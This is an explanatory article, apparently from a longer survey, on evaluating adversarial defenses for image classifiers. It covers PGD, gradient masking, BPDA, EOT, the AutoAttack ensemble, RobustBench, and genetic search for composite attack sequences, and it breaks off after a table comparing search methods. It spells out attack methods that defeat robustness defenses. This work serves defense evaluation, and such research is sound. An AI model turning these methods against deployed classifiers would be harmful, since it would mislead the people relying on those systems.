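# Automated search for attacks and attack ensembles that test adversarial defenses

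## Why evaluating a defense means choosing an attack

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine learning model get it wrong. In the best-studied cases, an attacker changes a photograph's pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier that had labeled the photograph correctly now mislabels it. A defense is any change to the model, its training or its input processing that aims to prevent this. Researchers evaluate a defense by attacking it, so the result depends on the attack as well as the defense. Experts have mostly chosen and tuned these attacks themselves, but since about 2020 several groups have written programs that do part of this work by combining known attacks, tuning them, or searching for the combination that works best against a given model.

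### Threat models and robust accuracy

A claim of robustness needs a statement of what the attacker may do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide this statement, the threat model, into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal is usually any wrong label, sometimes one particular wrong label. On knowledge, they advise assuming that the attacker knows the whole defense, as cryptographers do for ciphers. Researchers call an attack white-box if it uses the model's internals and black-box if it uses only the model's outputs. Capabilities are where the numbers come in, and "threat model" often means just these: the set of changes an attacker may make to an input. For an image x the usual set is

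{ z : d(x, z) ≤ ε }, where z must also be a valid image.

If d is the ℓ∞ distance, ε limits the change to each color value of each pixel. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small color photographs in ten classes, a common choice is ε = 8/255. Image files store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower each one by at most 8.

The true robust accuracy of a classifier is the share of test images that it labels correctly at every point of this set. Nobody can check every point, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values and each may take up to 17 levels. Researchers therefore run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. Since an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, and a stronger attack can only lower it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in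 *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that one working attack is enough to refute a defense, while the defender has to show that no attack works.

Accuracy under an attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and the bound can be very loose. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran four attacks on a CIFAR-10 model whose designers had reported 66.9% robust accuracy. Under the same threat model, the model's accuracy was 69.62%, 66.77%, 29.73% and 29.10% against the four attacks. The bound can also be tight. For one classifier of handwritten digits, their attacks left an accuracy of 93.96%, and a mathematical proof guarantees at least 93.32%, so the true value is within 0.64 points of the measured one. Such proofs are rare for large models, and without one, the measured accuracy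 alone doesn't show whether the bound is loose or tight. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that robust accuracy is commonly defined as accuracy under a particular attack with a fixed number of steps, which makes the attack part of the measure.

Evaluators can at least test whether an attack is strong enough. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) plant adversarial examples and check whether the attack finds them. For each test image, they sample some points well inside the allowed set and others on its edge. They replace only the defended model's last layer, training the new one to tell the two groups apart without error. Every edge point is then an adversarial example, and an attack that finds none is too weak to support a claim about the original model. Of 13 published defense evaluations, 11 failed this test.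 Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defenses, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two.

Even an exact robust accuracy would hide differences between test images, because it is an average over them. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) argues that a figure such as 90% at ε = 4/255 gives no information about the samples that are easiest to attack.

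### Projected gradient descent

Most attacks on image classifiers are variants of projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard method. Training adjusts a model's weights to make its errors smaller. PGD holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to make the error larger:

1. Choose a loss L, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The usual one is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class.
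2. Start from the original image or from a random point in the allowed set.
3. Compute the gradient of L with respect to the pixels. This takes one pass forward through the network and one pass back.
4. Move every pixel value by a fixed step size α in the direction that raises the loss. For an ℓ∞ threat model only the sign of the gradient matters.
5. Project: pull any value that has left the allowed set back to its nearest permitted level.
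6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for a set number of iterations. If the model still answers correctly, restart from a new random point.

In one line, with Π for the projection:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign ∇L(xₜ) )

Suppose an attack may change a pixel value of 100 by at most 8 and uses a step size of 2. A random start puts the pixel at 103. If the gradient stays positive, the pixel moves to 105, 107 and then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108.

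The loss surface has many peaks, and PGD may climb a low one. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks lay far apart but had very similar heights, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher ones, but acknowledged that it is impossible to be certain an attack has found the worst input.

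The conjecture did not hold up as a guide to evaluating other people's defenses. Croce and Hein trace many of PGD's failures to the fixed step size and to cross-entropy. The trouble with cross-entropy is visible in its gradient. Write z for the model's raw scores, y for the correct class and pᵢ for the probability of class i:

∇L = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ ∇zᵢ, summed over the wrong classes i.

If the model is so confident that p_y, the probability it gives the correct class, rounds to 1, every term of the cross-entropy gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the raw scores by a large constant has this effect without changing any of the model's predictions. One CIFAR-10 model had 81.30% accuracy on unaltered images and 79.67% under an improved PGD with cross-entropy loss. Its accuracy fell to 41.16% when the same optimizer used a loss that ignores the scale of the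 scores and targets nine wrong classes in turn.

### Gradient masking, BPDA and EOT

That model exhibits gradient masking, meaning that its gradients mislead or vanish, so gradient attacks fail even though adversarial inputs exist. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defense's design can cause this. A step with no usable derivative, such as rounding, shatters the gradient. Randomness in the defense makes any single gradient sample unreliable. A defense that runs a network repeatedly in a loop behaves like an extremely deep network, whose gradients vanish or explode. They examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on masking. They broke six of these completely and one partially.

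Their answer to a missing derivative is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Suppose a defense cleans each image with a function g before passing it to the classifier f, and g has no useful derivative. Since cleaning should change an image only slightly, g(x) ≈ x, and the derivative of g is roughly that of a function that does nothing. The attacker runs the real g on the forward pass and leaves it out on the backward pass:

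∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, taken at the point g(x).

When the output of a defense's non-differentiable step g is not close to its input, BPDA can replace g with any differentiable function that approximates it. BPDA makes this replacement only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also replaced g on the forward pass, the attack failed entirely on one defense and was many times weaker on another. Because the approximate gradient is slightly wrong at every step, BPDA often needs more steps than an attack that uses exact gradients.

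The standard way to attack a randomized defense is expectation over transformation (EOT). If the defense applies a random change t to each input, the attacker targets the average output over many draws of t. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so at each step the attacker computes several gradients at the same point, each with a new draw of t, and averages them. Croce and Hein use 20 gradients per step, which takes 20 times as much computation as using one.

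Comparing attacks can reveal gradient masking. Black-box attacks should do worse than white-box ones because they use less information, so if they do better, the gradients are probably at fault. The same is true if a one-step attack beats an iterative one, or if random sampling finds adversarial examples where PGD finds none. Designers of new defenses now report such checks. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) proposes a defense that kept 81.81% accuracy under a black-box attack and 76.63% under AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks, which is the order expected without masking. The paper also cites the continued drop in accuracy from 10 to 100 PGD steps as reassuring. But Carlini and colleagues consider an attack converged only when doubling its steps no longer helps, so this drop also means PGD should be run for more steps. The paper acknowledges that stronger adaptive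 attacks, which are designed or tuned for this defense, may lower the reported accuracy.

Eight years after the ICLR study, *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review with a testing tool, still lists gradient masking as unresolved. One example it gives is defenses that clean images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, for which the usual code computes wrong gradients. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds the same mistake in research on attacks that reconstruct a model's training data. The defenses altered the gradients that these attacks depend on, and their designers tested them with fixed attacks at fixed settings. Simple adaptive changes to the attacks recovered substantially more private data.

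### The attacker's choices as variables

By this point the attacker has made a good many decisions, and a poor one anywhere can make a weak defense look strong:

- The loss. The model that went from 79.67% to 41.16% shows how much can hang on it.
- The optimizer, meaning the rule that turns information about the model into the next change to the image. On another CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein tested, one gradient attack broke no image at all and left accuracy at 79.28%, while an attack by random search left 20.44%.
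- The settings, such as the number of steps and the step size. Carlini and colleagues warn that these can change success rates by an order of magnitude.
- The starting point and the number of restarts.
- Changes to the network, such as BPDA or the removal of a layer. The attacker computes the adversarial example on the altered network, then checks it on the real one.
- The order of attacks, if there is more than one.

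An expert makes these choices by studying the defense, trying an attack and adjusting it. Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defenses this way in 2020. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021), Yao, Bielik and colleagues observed that such hand-built attacks reuse the same parts, and they defined the choices as a search space 𝒜. Automated search treats each choice as a variable and looks for the attack a in 𝒜 that produces valid adversarial examples for the largest share of inputs. It can recombine parts that someone has put into 𝒜, but it can't find an attack that needs a new idea.

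### Ensembles and sequences

Attacks can be combined in an ensemble or in a sequence. In an ensemble, each attack runs independently from the original image, and the ensemble succeeds if any attack does. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) defines the ensemble's Q as the maximum of its members' Q values, where Q is 1 if an attack breaks the image and 0 otherwise. In a sequence, each attack starts from the output of the previous one.

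Suppose that attack A alone breaks images 1 and 2 out of five, and attack B alone breaks images 2 and 3.

| Image | A alone | B alone | Ensemble of A and B | A then B, final output | A then B, both outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | breaks | – | breaks | – | breaks |
| 2 | breaks | breaks | breaks | breaks | breaks |
| 3 | – | breaks | breaks | breaks | breaks |
| 4 | – | – | – | breaks | breaks |
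| 5 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Robust accuracy | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The ensemble breaks every image that either attack breaks alone, here images 1 to 3, and can never break more. The sequence also breaks image 4, because attack A moves it close to the point where the model changes its answer and B then moves it past that point. But the sequence loses image 1, because B starts from an image that already fools the model and moves it back. *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) avoids that loss by keeping the intermediate outputs as well, as in the last column. This guarantees every image that A breaks, but not every image that B would break alone. B never runs from the original image, and it might have failed on image 3 after A had moved it.

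Mao and colleagues combined an attack that rotates or shifts the picture with a one-step gradient attack. Running the gradient attack second gave a 26% higher error rate than the ensemble of the two. When attacks run in sequence, the program has to project the image back into the allowed set between attacks, because two attacks that each change a pixel by up to 8 could together change it by 16.

An ensemble of attacks is stronger than its best member only if the others break images that it misses, so combining two near-copies of PGD would gain almost nothing. On the model where the best of Croce and Hein's four attacks left a robust accuracy of 29.10%, counting an image as broken if any of the four broke it lowered it to 26.93%.

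### Search cost and run cost

Automated search requires computation to find an attack, in addition to the computation needed to run it. Researchers often measure the computation for running an attack in gradient evaluations. For example, PGD with 100 steps and 10 restarts needs up to 1,000 per image. This measure omits the computation used by black-box attacks, which can query a model thousands of times without computing a gradient.

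An attack that is fast to run can take a long time to find. Mao and colleagues report that their sequence needs 800 gradient evaluations to run, against 4,850 for AutoAttack, but the search for it took three GPU-days. They then reused the sequence on other models without searching again, so the search time is spread over many evaluations. Yao and colleagues run a new search for each defense. On one CIFAR-10 model, their search took 88 minutes and found an attack that runs in 20 minutes, compared with 25 for AutoAttack. If speed were the only aim, it would take 18 runs to make up for the search time.

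## AutoAttack: a fixed ensemble of four attacks

AutoAttack does no searching, because Croce and Hein fixed its four attacks and all their settings in 2020. Everyone who tests a new model with it runs the same program. Croce and Hein wanted evaluations not to depend on the evaluator's judgment. They observed that even papers that tried to follow the published guidelines could estimate robustness poorly, because each designer still had to tune the attacks for each new defense. Later search systems use AutoAttack as the baseline they try to beat.

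Two of the four attacks use Auto-PGD, an improved form of PGD, with different loss functions. The third, FAB, also uses gradients but searches for the smallest change to the input that causes a misclassification. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that needs no gradients.

### Auto-PGD

The user has to choose PGD's step size, and the best value differs from model to model. Croce and Hein found two more faults in the standard attack. It doesn't adjust to the number of steps left, and the loss usually levels off after a few steps, so a run of 1,000 steps may be hardly stronger than a run of 100. It also doesn't adjust to whether the loss is still rising.

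Auto-PGD leaves only one number to the user, the total number of steps N. For an ℓ∞ threat model, each step has two parts:

zₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + η · sign ∇L(xₖ) )

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + 0.75 (zₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + 0.25 (xₖ − xₖ₋₁) )

The first line is an ordinary PGD step of size η. The second takes three quarters of that step and adds a quarter of the previous move. This momentum term keeps the attack from reversing completely whenever the gradient changes sign.

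The first step size is 2ε, the full width of the allowed range. For a pixel value of 100 that the attack may change by at most 8, η starts at 16. If the gradient is positive, the first step would move the value to 116, and the projection cuts it back to 108. If the gradient then turns negative, z is 92, the lower limit, and the new value is 108 + 0.75 × (−16) + 0.25 × 8 = 98. Steps this large let the attack explore the whole allowed set before it concentrates on one region.

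At certain checkpoints the attack decides whether to halve the step size. The gaps between checkpoints start at 22% of N and shrink by 3 percentage points each time, down to a minimum of 6%. With N = 100, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack halves η if either of these conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. At step 22, this means 16 or fewer of the 22.
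2. The attack kept η unchanged at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss so far has not improved since then. This catches an attack that is going round in circles.

After halving the step size, the attack continues from the point with the highest loss so far. Smaller steps make the search more local, so it makes sense to search around the best point.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models, using the same number of steps and restarts for every attack. The six versions covered three step sizes, each with and without momentum. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD did better than the best of the six on 32 models. The average gain was small. Auto-PGD left 54.00% robust accuracy, against 54.84% for the version of PGD that was most often the strongest. But with Auto-PGD, an evaluator doesn't have to guess which step size will work best. It did worse than PGD mainly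 on models with gradient masking, where PGD did best with a constant step of 2ε. Croce and Hein describe PGD with such large steps as a kind of informed random search.

### The DLR loss

Changing the loss made a larger difference. Cross-entropy fails when a model's logits, its raw scores for the classes, are very large. Croce and Hein replaced it with the difference of logits ratio, or DLR. Write z_y for the logit of the correct class and z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎, z₍₃₎ for the logits in descending order:

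DLR = − ( z_y − largest logit among the wrong classes ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the model is right and becomes positive once it is wrong.

Suppose the logits are 10, 8 and 5, and the first class is correct. Then DLR = −(10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = −0.4. If the designer multiplies all logits by 100, they become 1,000, 800 and 500, and DLR is −200/500 = −0.4 again. The scaling doesn't change the loss at any image, so it doesn't change the gradient either.

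The cross-entropy gradient, in contrast, can become zero when the logits are multiplied by 100. With logits 10, 8 and 5, the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.876, and the loss gradient is the sum of the three logit gradients with weights −0.124, 0.118 and 0.006. After the multiplication, the second class has a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. The usual 32-bit number format cannot represent positive values much below 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores this probability as zero and that of the correct class as exactly 1, which makes all three weights zero.

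Croce and Hein checked this explanation on the CIFAR-10 model that had kept 79.67% accuracy under a cross-entropy attack. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero. When they divided its logits by constants of up to 1,000, ordinary PGD with cross-entropy gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

An older alternative, the Carlini–Wagner loss, is the largest wrong logit minus the correct one. It avoids the vanishing probabilities but still grows with the scale of the logits. On individual models, it left robust accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did, and at most 5 points lower.

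AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR, which tries to raise one chosen wrong class t above the correct class:

targeted DLR = − ( z_y − z_t ) / ( z₍₁₎ − ½ (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎) )

The denominator had to change because, with the old one, the numerator and denominator would be equal if t ranked third. The loss would then stay at −1, with no gradient to follow. The new denominator requires a model with at least four classes.

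Auto-PGD uses this loss to target, one at a time, the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. These are all the wrong classes in CIFAR-10, but only nine of 999 in ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. On one CIFAR-10 model, untargeted DLR with five restarts left 48.41% accuracy, and the targeted version left 35.93%. The targeted version was stronger on 35 of 36 models across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

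### FAB and Square Attack

Auto-PGD searches the allowed set for the highest loss. FAB (fast adaptive boundary) searches for the misclassified image nearest to the original, and the evaluator then checks whether that image lies within ε. At each step, FAB treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat and computes the closest point on it.

For an ℓ∞ threat model, this distance is the gap between the two logits divided by the sum of the absolute values of the gap's gradient. With color values on a scale from 0 to 1, a gap of 2 and a gradient sum of 100 give a distance of 0.02, or about 5/255. The real boundary is curved, so FAB repeats the calculation, pulling each new point toward the original image. When it finds a misclassified point, it moves back along the line to the original to look for a closer one. Multiplying the logits by 100 multiplies both the gap and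 its gradient by 100, so the distance stays the same. On the model with the vanishing cross-entropy gradient, FAB reduced accuracy to 40.73%, slightly lower than targeted Auto-PGD did.

The original FAB computes a gradient for every class at every step, which takes too much computation for 1,000 classes. AutoAttack therefore uses a version that targets one class at a time, again for nine classes.

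Square Attack uses only the model's output scores. It picks a random square in the image, changes the colors inside it, projects the result into the allowed set and queries the model. It keeps the change if the loss improves and discards it otherwise. The squares shrink as the attack goes on. Because the attack never computes a gradient, gradient masking can't misdirect it.

### Budgets and the cascade

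The standard version runs up to 100 steps of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 900 steps with targeted DLR, 900 steps of FAB and 5,000 Square Attack queries on each image. Few images need all four attacks, so the program runs them in this order as a cascade, in which each attack receives only the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Every attack starts again from the original image, which makes AutoAttack an ensemble, although descriptions often call it a sequence. Skipping the broken images therefore saves computation without changing the result.

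The cascade saves fewer queries on more robust models, because more images reach the later attacks. In *Less is more?* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues measured AutoAttack after each stage on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and four models, counting each forward or backward pass as a query. On a model with masked gradients, the first attack succeeded on 64% of the images, and the whole cascade averaged 1,818 queries per image. On a more robust model, the first attack succeeded on 29%, and the cascade averaged 6,683 queries.

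Melis and colleagues also tested whether the last two attacks, FAB and Square Attack, are worth running. On three models trained on adversarial examples, a method called adversarial training, adding them to the two Auto-PGD attacks raised the success rate by at most 0.2 points and made the run about four times as long. On the model with masked gradients, FAB added nothing, but Square Attack raised the success rate by about 10 points. An evaluator who knew in advance that a model's gradients were sound could skip both FAB and Square Attack. Usually nobody knows this, and running Square Attack is a way to find out. Other researchers have since built faster substitutes for AutoAttack.

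### What AutoAttack did to published defenses

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent defense papers, 43 trained for ℓ∞ threat models and six for ℓ2, where ε limits the overall Euclidean size of the change. They requested models that had not been released or retrained them from the published code. They used the same settings on every model. For all but one model, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight, including a classifier of handwritten digits that fell from 64.25% to zero.

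The exception was a CIFAR-10 model with a reported accuracy of 52.81%; its accuracy under AutoAttack was slightly higher, at 52.84%. The model's designers had tested it with a variant of PGD using 180 restarts of 200 steps each, or up to 36,000 steps per image.

To see how much each attack contributed, Croce and Hein also ran each one alone on every image:

| Attack | Budget per image | Models where it alone beat the published figure (of 49) | Largest gap behind the best single attack |
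|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 100 steps | 21 | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 9 × 100 steps | 45 | under 12 points |
| Targeted FAB | 9 × 100 steps | 39 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 17 | 70 points |

The cross-entropy attack failed worst on a model that kept 89.48% accuracy under it but fell to zero under targeted DLR. The figure for Square Attack understates how badly it can fail. On one model in the paper's appendix, it left 88.55% accuracy, while targeted DLR left 0.01%. Used alone, three of the four attacks would therefore have made at least one defense look much more robust than it was.

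Targeted DLR comes closest to being sufficient alone, but Square Attack was the strongest single attack on most of the handwritten-digit models and on a CIFAR-10 defense called k-winners-take-all. This defense keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. The function that such a network computes has jumps, and gradients give little information about what lies beyond a jump. The model's accuracy was 32.34% under targeted DLR, 20.44% under Square Attack, and 18.50% under all four attacks together.

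Combining attacks barely lowers accuracy further on the best models. On the strongest CIFAR-10 model in the study, targeted DLR alone left accuracy at 59.54%, and the whole ensemble left it at 59.53%. The gain is larger on defenses that partly mask their gradients, where different attacks succeed on different images. On one of these, the best single attack left accuracy at 35.41%, and the ensemble left it at 34.22%.

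### Randomized defenses

A randomized model can give different answers for the same image, so Croce and Hein changed the ensemble for such models. Auto-PGD uses EOT and the untargeted losses. Square Attack keeps a change only if it helps on average over 20 passes through the model, and it stops after 1,000 iterations because each iteration takes more computation. They left out FAB because it stops at or very near the boundary between classes, where a little randomness can restore the correct answer.

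The evaluation covered six randomized models, three of them at two values of ε, and in all nine cases robust accuracy was lower than reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points in seven cases and 25 in three. One model's robust accuracy fell from 47.6% to 9.92%. Cross-entropy is the less reliable loss on deterministic models, but it worked better in most of these tests. Attacks that use it keep lowering the model's confidence in the correct class after the prediction is already wrong, which makes the input more likely to stay misclassified on the next random draw.

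For that model and a close relative, the team attacked a third version of the same model, on which the randomness had little effect, and reused the resulting images instead of averaging over the randomness. The released software's option for randomized models contains only the two Auto-PGD attacks, so it lacks the black-box check that exposed k-winners-take-all.

### RobustBench

A test with fixed settings makes it possible to rank defenses. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard for image classifiers with AutoAttack as the standard evaluation. The leaderboard limits perturbations to ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and to 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. The organizers run the attack themselves on submitted models. They promised to adopt any other parameter-free attack that consistently did better with similar compute.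 *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, from September 2026, still describes AutoAttack as the tool RobustBench currently uses.

The leaderboard accepts only models that meet three conditions:

- Their gradients are generally not zero. Otherwise an evaluator needs a method such as BPDA, which is hard to standardize.
- They are deterministic. For a randomized model, even the definition of robust accuracy changes.
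- They do not solve an optimization problem each time they classify an image. Computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or extremely expensive.

Croce and colleagues argue that defenses outside these limits often make gradient attacks harder without improving robustness much. They acknowledge that the rules may bias the leaderboard, but they chose to leave some defenses out so that they could test the rest reliably.

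In 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model for ℓ∞ on RobustBench has 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. It was published at a 2024 conference and trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. The best model from 2019 on the same list has 59.53% robust accuracy, and the best from early 2021 has 66.58%. The newest entries date from 2024. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench is 42.66%, also counting attacks other than AutoAttack.

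### Warning flags

RobustBench lists accuracy under AutoAttack separately from the lowest accuracy that any evaluation has found, because AutoAttack can overestimate robustness, as it did for the k-winners-take-all model. Square Attack lowered that model's accuracy by more than 10 points after the gradient attacks had finished, a sign of gradient masking. When Croce and colleagues reran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one, accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

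They then built this comparison into AutoAttack, which prints a warning if Square Attack brings robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient attacks reached. It also prints warnings if a model seems to break one of the leaderboard's rules, for instance by giving random outputs. The warnings don't change the attack, so the evaluator has to notice them and choose a better attack.

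The main flag can only catch a defense if Square Attack succeeds against it. MeanSparse, a 2024 defense, adds an operator to an already robust network. AutoAttack measured its robust accuracy at 75.28%, which would have put it at the top of the CIFAR-10 list. Auto-PGD with BPDA then lowered that to 73.10%, below the leader. RobustBench shows the lower figure as the best known but does not flag the model's evaluation as potentially unreliable. Hand-built and searched attacks have shown that AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of other defenses too.

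### Objections to AutoAttack as a benchmark

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that changes of 8/255 are unrealistically strong because a simple program can detect them. Their detector breaks an image down into its spatial frequencies and passes the strength of each one to a standard classifier, such as a random forest. An attack counts as a success only if it fools the image classifier and also gets past the detector:

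success under detection = success rate × share of adversarial images that the detector misses.

On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled the image classifier every time, but the random forest detector flagged every altered image, so AutoAttack's success under detection was zero. Two older attacks that search for very small changes, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, also fooled the classifier every time, and the detector missed 53% of DeepFool's images and 43% of Carlini–Wagner's. AutoAttack was also easier to detect at higher resolution. On ImageNet pictures, its success under detection fell from 11% at 32 pixels across to 0.67% at 128. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that rankings on small CIFAR-10 images may not carry over to practical applications.

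The same experiments weaken the case against AutoAttack in particular. Ordinary PGD, and even an attack with a single gradient step, also scored zero against this detector on CIFAR-10. The detector seems to pick up any attack that uses the full ℓ∞ allowance. At ε = 2/255 on the 32-pixel ImageNet images, AutoAttack still fooled the classifier every time, and the detector missed 46% of its images, close to the 48% for Carlini–Wagner. A second detector, which also uses the network's internal activations, missed only 4%.

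Lorenz and colleagues' experiments have two further problems. They attacked ordinary networks without adversarial training, which very small changes to the input can fool. Fooling a robust network takes larger changes, so DeepFool might be much easier to detect there. They also didn't tune any attack to evade the detector, as an attacker who knew about it would. Croce and Hein cite a 2017 paper in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods.

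AutoAttack also can't distinguish between undefended models. RobustBench lists an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.0% under attack. At ε = 8/255, AutoAttack succeeded on every image against all the undefended networks that Lorenz and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet pictures or celebrity faces. One alternative is to use a weaker attack, as Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) did in *Beyond Accuracy*. They measured the robustness of 326 ImageNet models with one-step and ordinary PGD, and reached very similar conclusions when they compared this measure with AutoAttack. Weaker attacks can give undefended models different scores, but the differences may partly reflect how well each model resists a poor attack.

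A smaller ε is the more principled remedy, and it works on some data. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network that Lorenz and colleagues used, AutoAttack succeeded on 100% of images at 4/255, 94% at 2/255, 56% at 1/255 and 23% at 0.5/255. On ImageNet pictures 128 pixels across, it succeeded on every image even at 0.5/255, which is half the smallest difference an ordinary image file can store, so there is little room to go lower.

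### A minimal test

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as "the minimal test for any new defense" and said they did not consider it the ultimate attack. Unlike with a search, designers know in advance which attacks a fixed test will use, and they may adapt a defense to them, intentionally or not. Because of this risk, Croce and colleagues invited other researchers to submit adaptive attacks. RobustBench's software page describes fixed and adaptive evaluations as complementary.

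How much those attacks add depends on the defense. The three leading CIFAR-10 models of 2021 all used adversarial training, and when their designers added a further attack to AutoAttack, robust accuracy fell by 0.01 to 0.06 points. Researchers have long tried out new attacks on the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, where the best and second-best attacks on record in 2021 were 0.03 points apart. Croce and colleagues warn that attacks may overfit to this familiar model, and recommend comparing new attacks on many models. By 2021, RobustBench offered more than 80 models for download. Those models and AutoAttack's scores on them gave the builders of search systems a common baseline, though only for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 threat models. Other groups have built versions of AutoAttack for other norms.

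## Composite Adversarial Attacks: searching for a sequence of attacks

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every model. Composite Adversarial Attacks (CAA), by Mao and colleagues, uses a program to choose which attacks to run, in what order and with what settings. The program searches for the sequence that makes the model misclassify the most images with the least computation.

### The space of policies

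They call a sequence with its settings a policy. A policy of length N is

s(x) = A_N( … A₂( A₁(x; ε₁, t₁); ε₂, t₂ ) … ; ε_N, t_N )

Each Aᵢ is an attack from a fixed pool. The magnitude εᵢ is the most the attack may change its own input, and tᵢ is its number of steps. The search leaves out step size because the attacks adjust it automatically, as Auto-PGD does.

Between attacks, the program re-projects the image to keep the total change within the limit. For an ℓ∞ threat model, it clips the change to any pixel value that exceeds the limit. For an ℓ2 threat model, it can scale down the whole change until its ℓ2 norm is within the limit.

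The ℓ∞ pool contains six attacks:

- FGSM takes a single gradient step.
- PGD is the ordinary version with cross-entropy loss.
- MI is an iterative gradient attack with momentum.
- CW is PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss.
- MultiTargeted runs PGD nine times, each time trying to raise a different wrong logit above the correct one.
- SPSA estimates gradients from pairs of queries.

A seventh operation leaves the image alone, so a search for policies of length three can also return a shorter one. Each magnitude and each number of steps can take eight values. For most of the ℓ∞ gradient attacks these are 1/255 to 8/255 and 25 to 200 steps. The number of policies of length three is therefore

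(8 × 8 × 7)³ = 448³ ≈ 90 million.

Many of these are duplicates, since the do-nothing operation has no settings and FGSM always takes one step. Removing them leaves about 36 million, still far too many to run.

### The objective and the genetic search

The search looks for the policy with the lowest value of

L = −(number of images broken) + α · (t₁ + … + t_N),

where α sets how heavily each step counts against a policy. For ℓ∞ policies α is 0.001, and the search uses 4,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Breaking one more image is then worth 1,000 steps, but three gradient attacks can use only 600 steps between them. Among such policies, the second term does no more than break ties. The formula also undercounts MultiTargeted, which needs 450 gradient evaluations for 50 steps because it runs once for each of nine classes. Liu and colleagues, who built a competing system, object that the user has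 to set both α and the length N.

Mao and colleagues search with NSGA-II, a 2002 genetic algorithm for problems with more than one objective. It compares policies by dominance. Suppose policy P leaves 50% robust accuracy and takes 400 steps, Q leaves 51% and takes 200, and R leaves 52% and takes 300. Q dominates R because it leaves lower accuracy and takes fewer steps. P and Q don't dominate each other, since P is stronger but Q takes fewer steps. The policies that no other policy dominates, here P and Q, form the Pareto front.

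The search then works like this:

1. Create 20 random policies and run each one on the search images.
2. Choose parents in small tournaments, which the better-ranked policy wins.
3. Produce ten offspring. Crossover joins part of one parent to part of another, and mutation changes an attack or a setting at random.
4. Run the offspring, add them to the population and keep the best policies. When policies rank equally, prefer those in less crowded parts of the front.
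5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 40 generations, then return the policy with the lowest L.

The search takes about 420 policy evaluations. Mao and colleagues compared it with three other ways of searching the same space. One, reinforcement learning, trains a small network to propose policies and rewards it for strong ones. Another, Bayesian optimization, fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next policy.

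| Search method | Robust accuracy left by the best policy | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, 100 policies | 52.09% | 8 hours |
| Reinforcement learning | 51.44% | 5 GPU-days |
| Bayesian optimization | 50.02% | 5 GPU-days |
| NSGA-II | 49.18% | 3 GPU-days |

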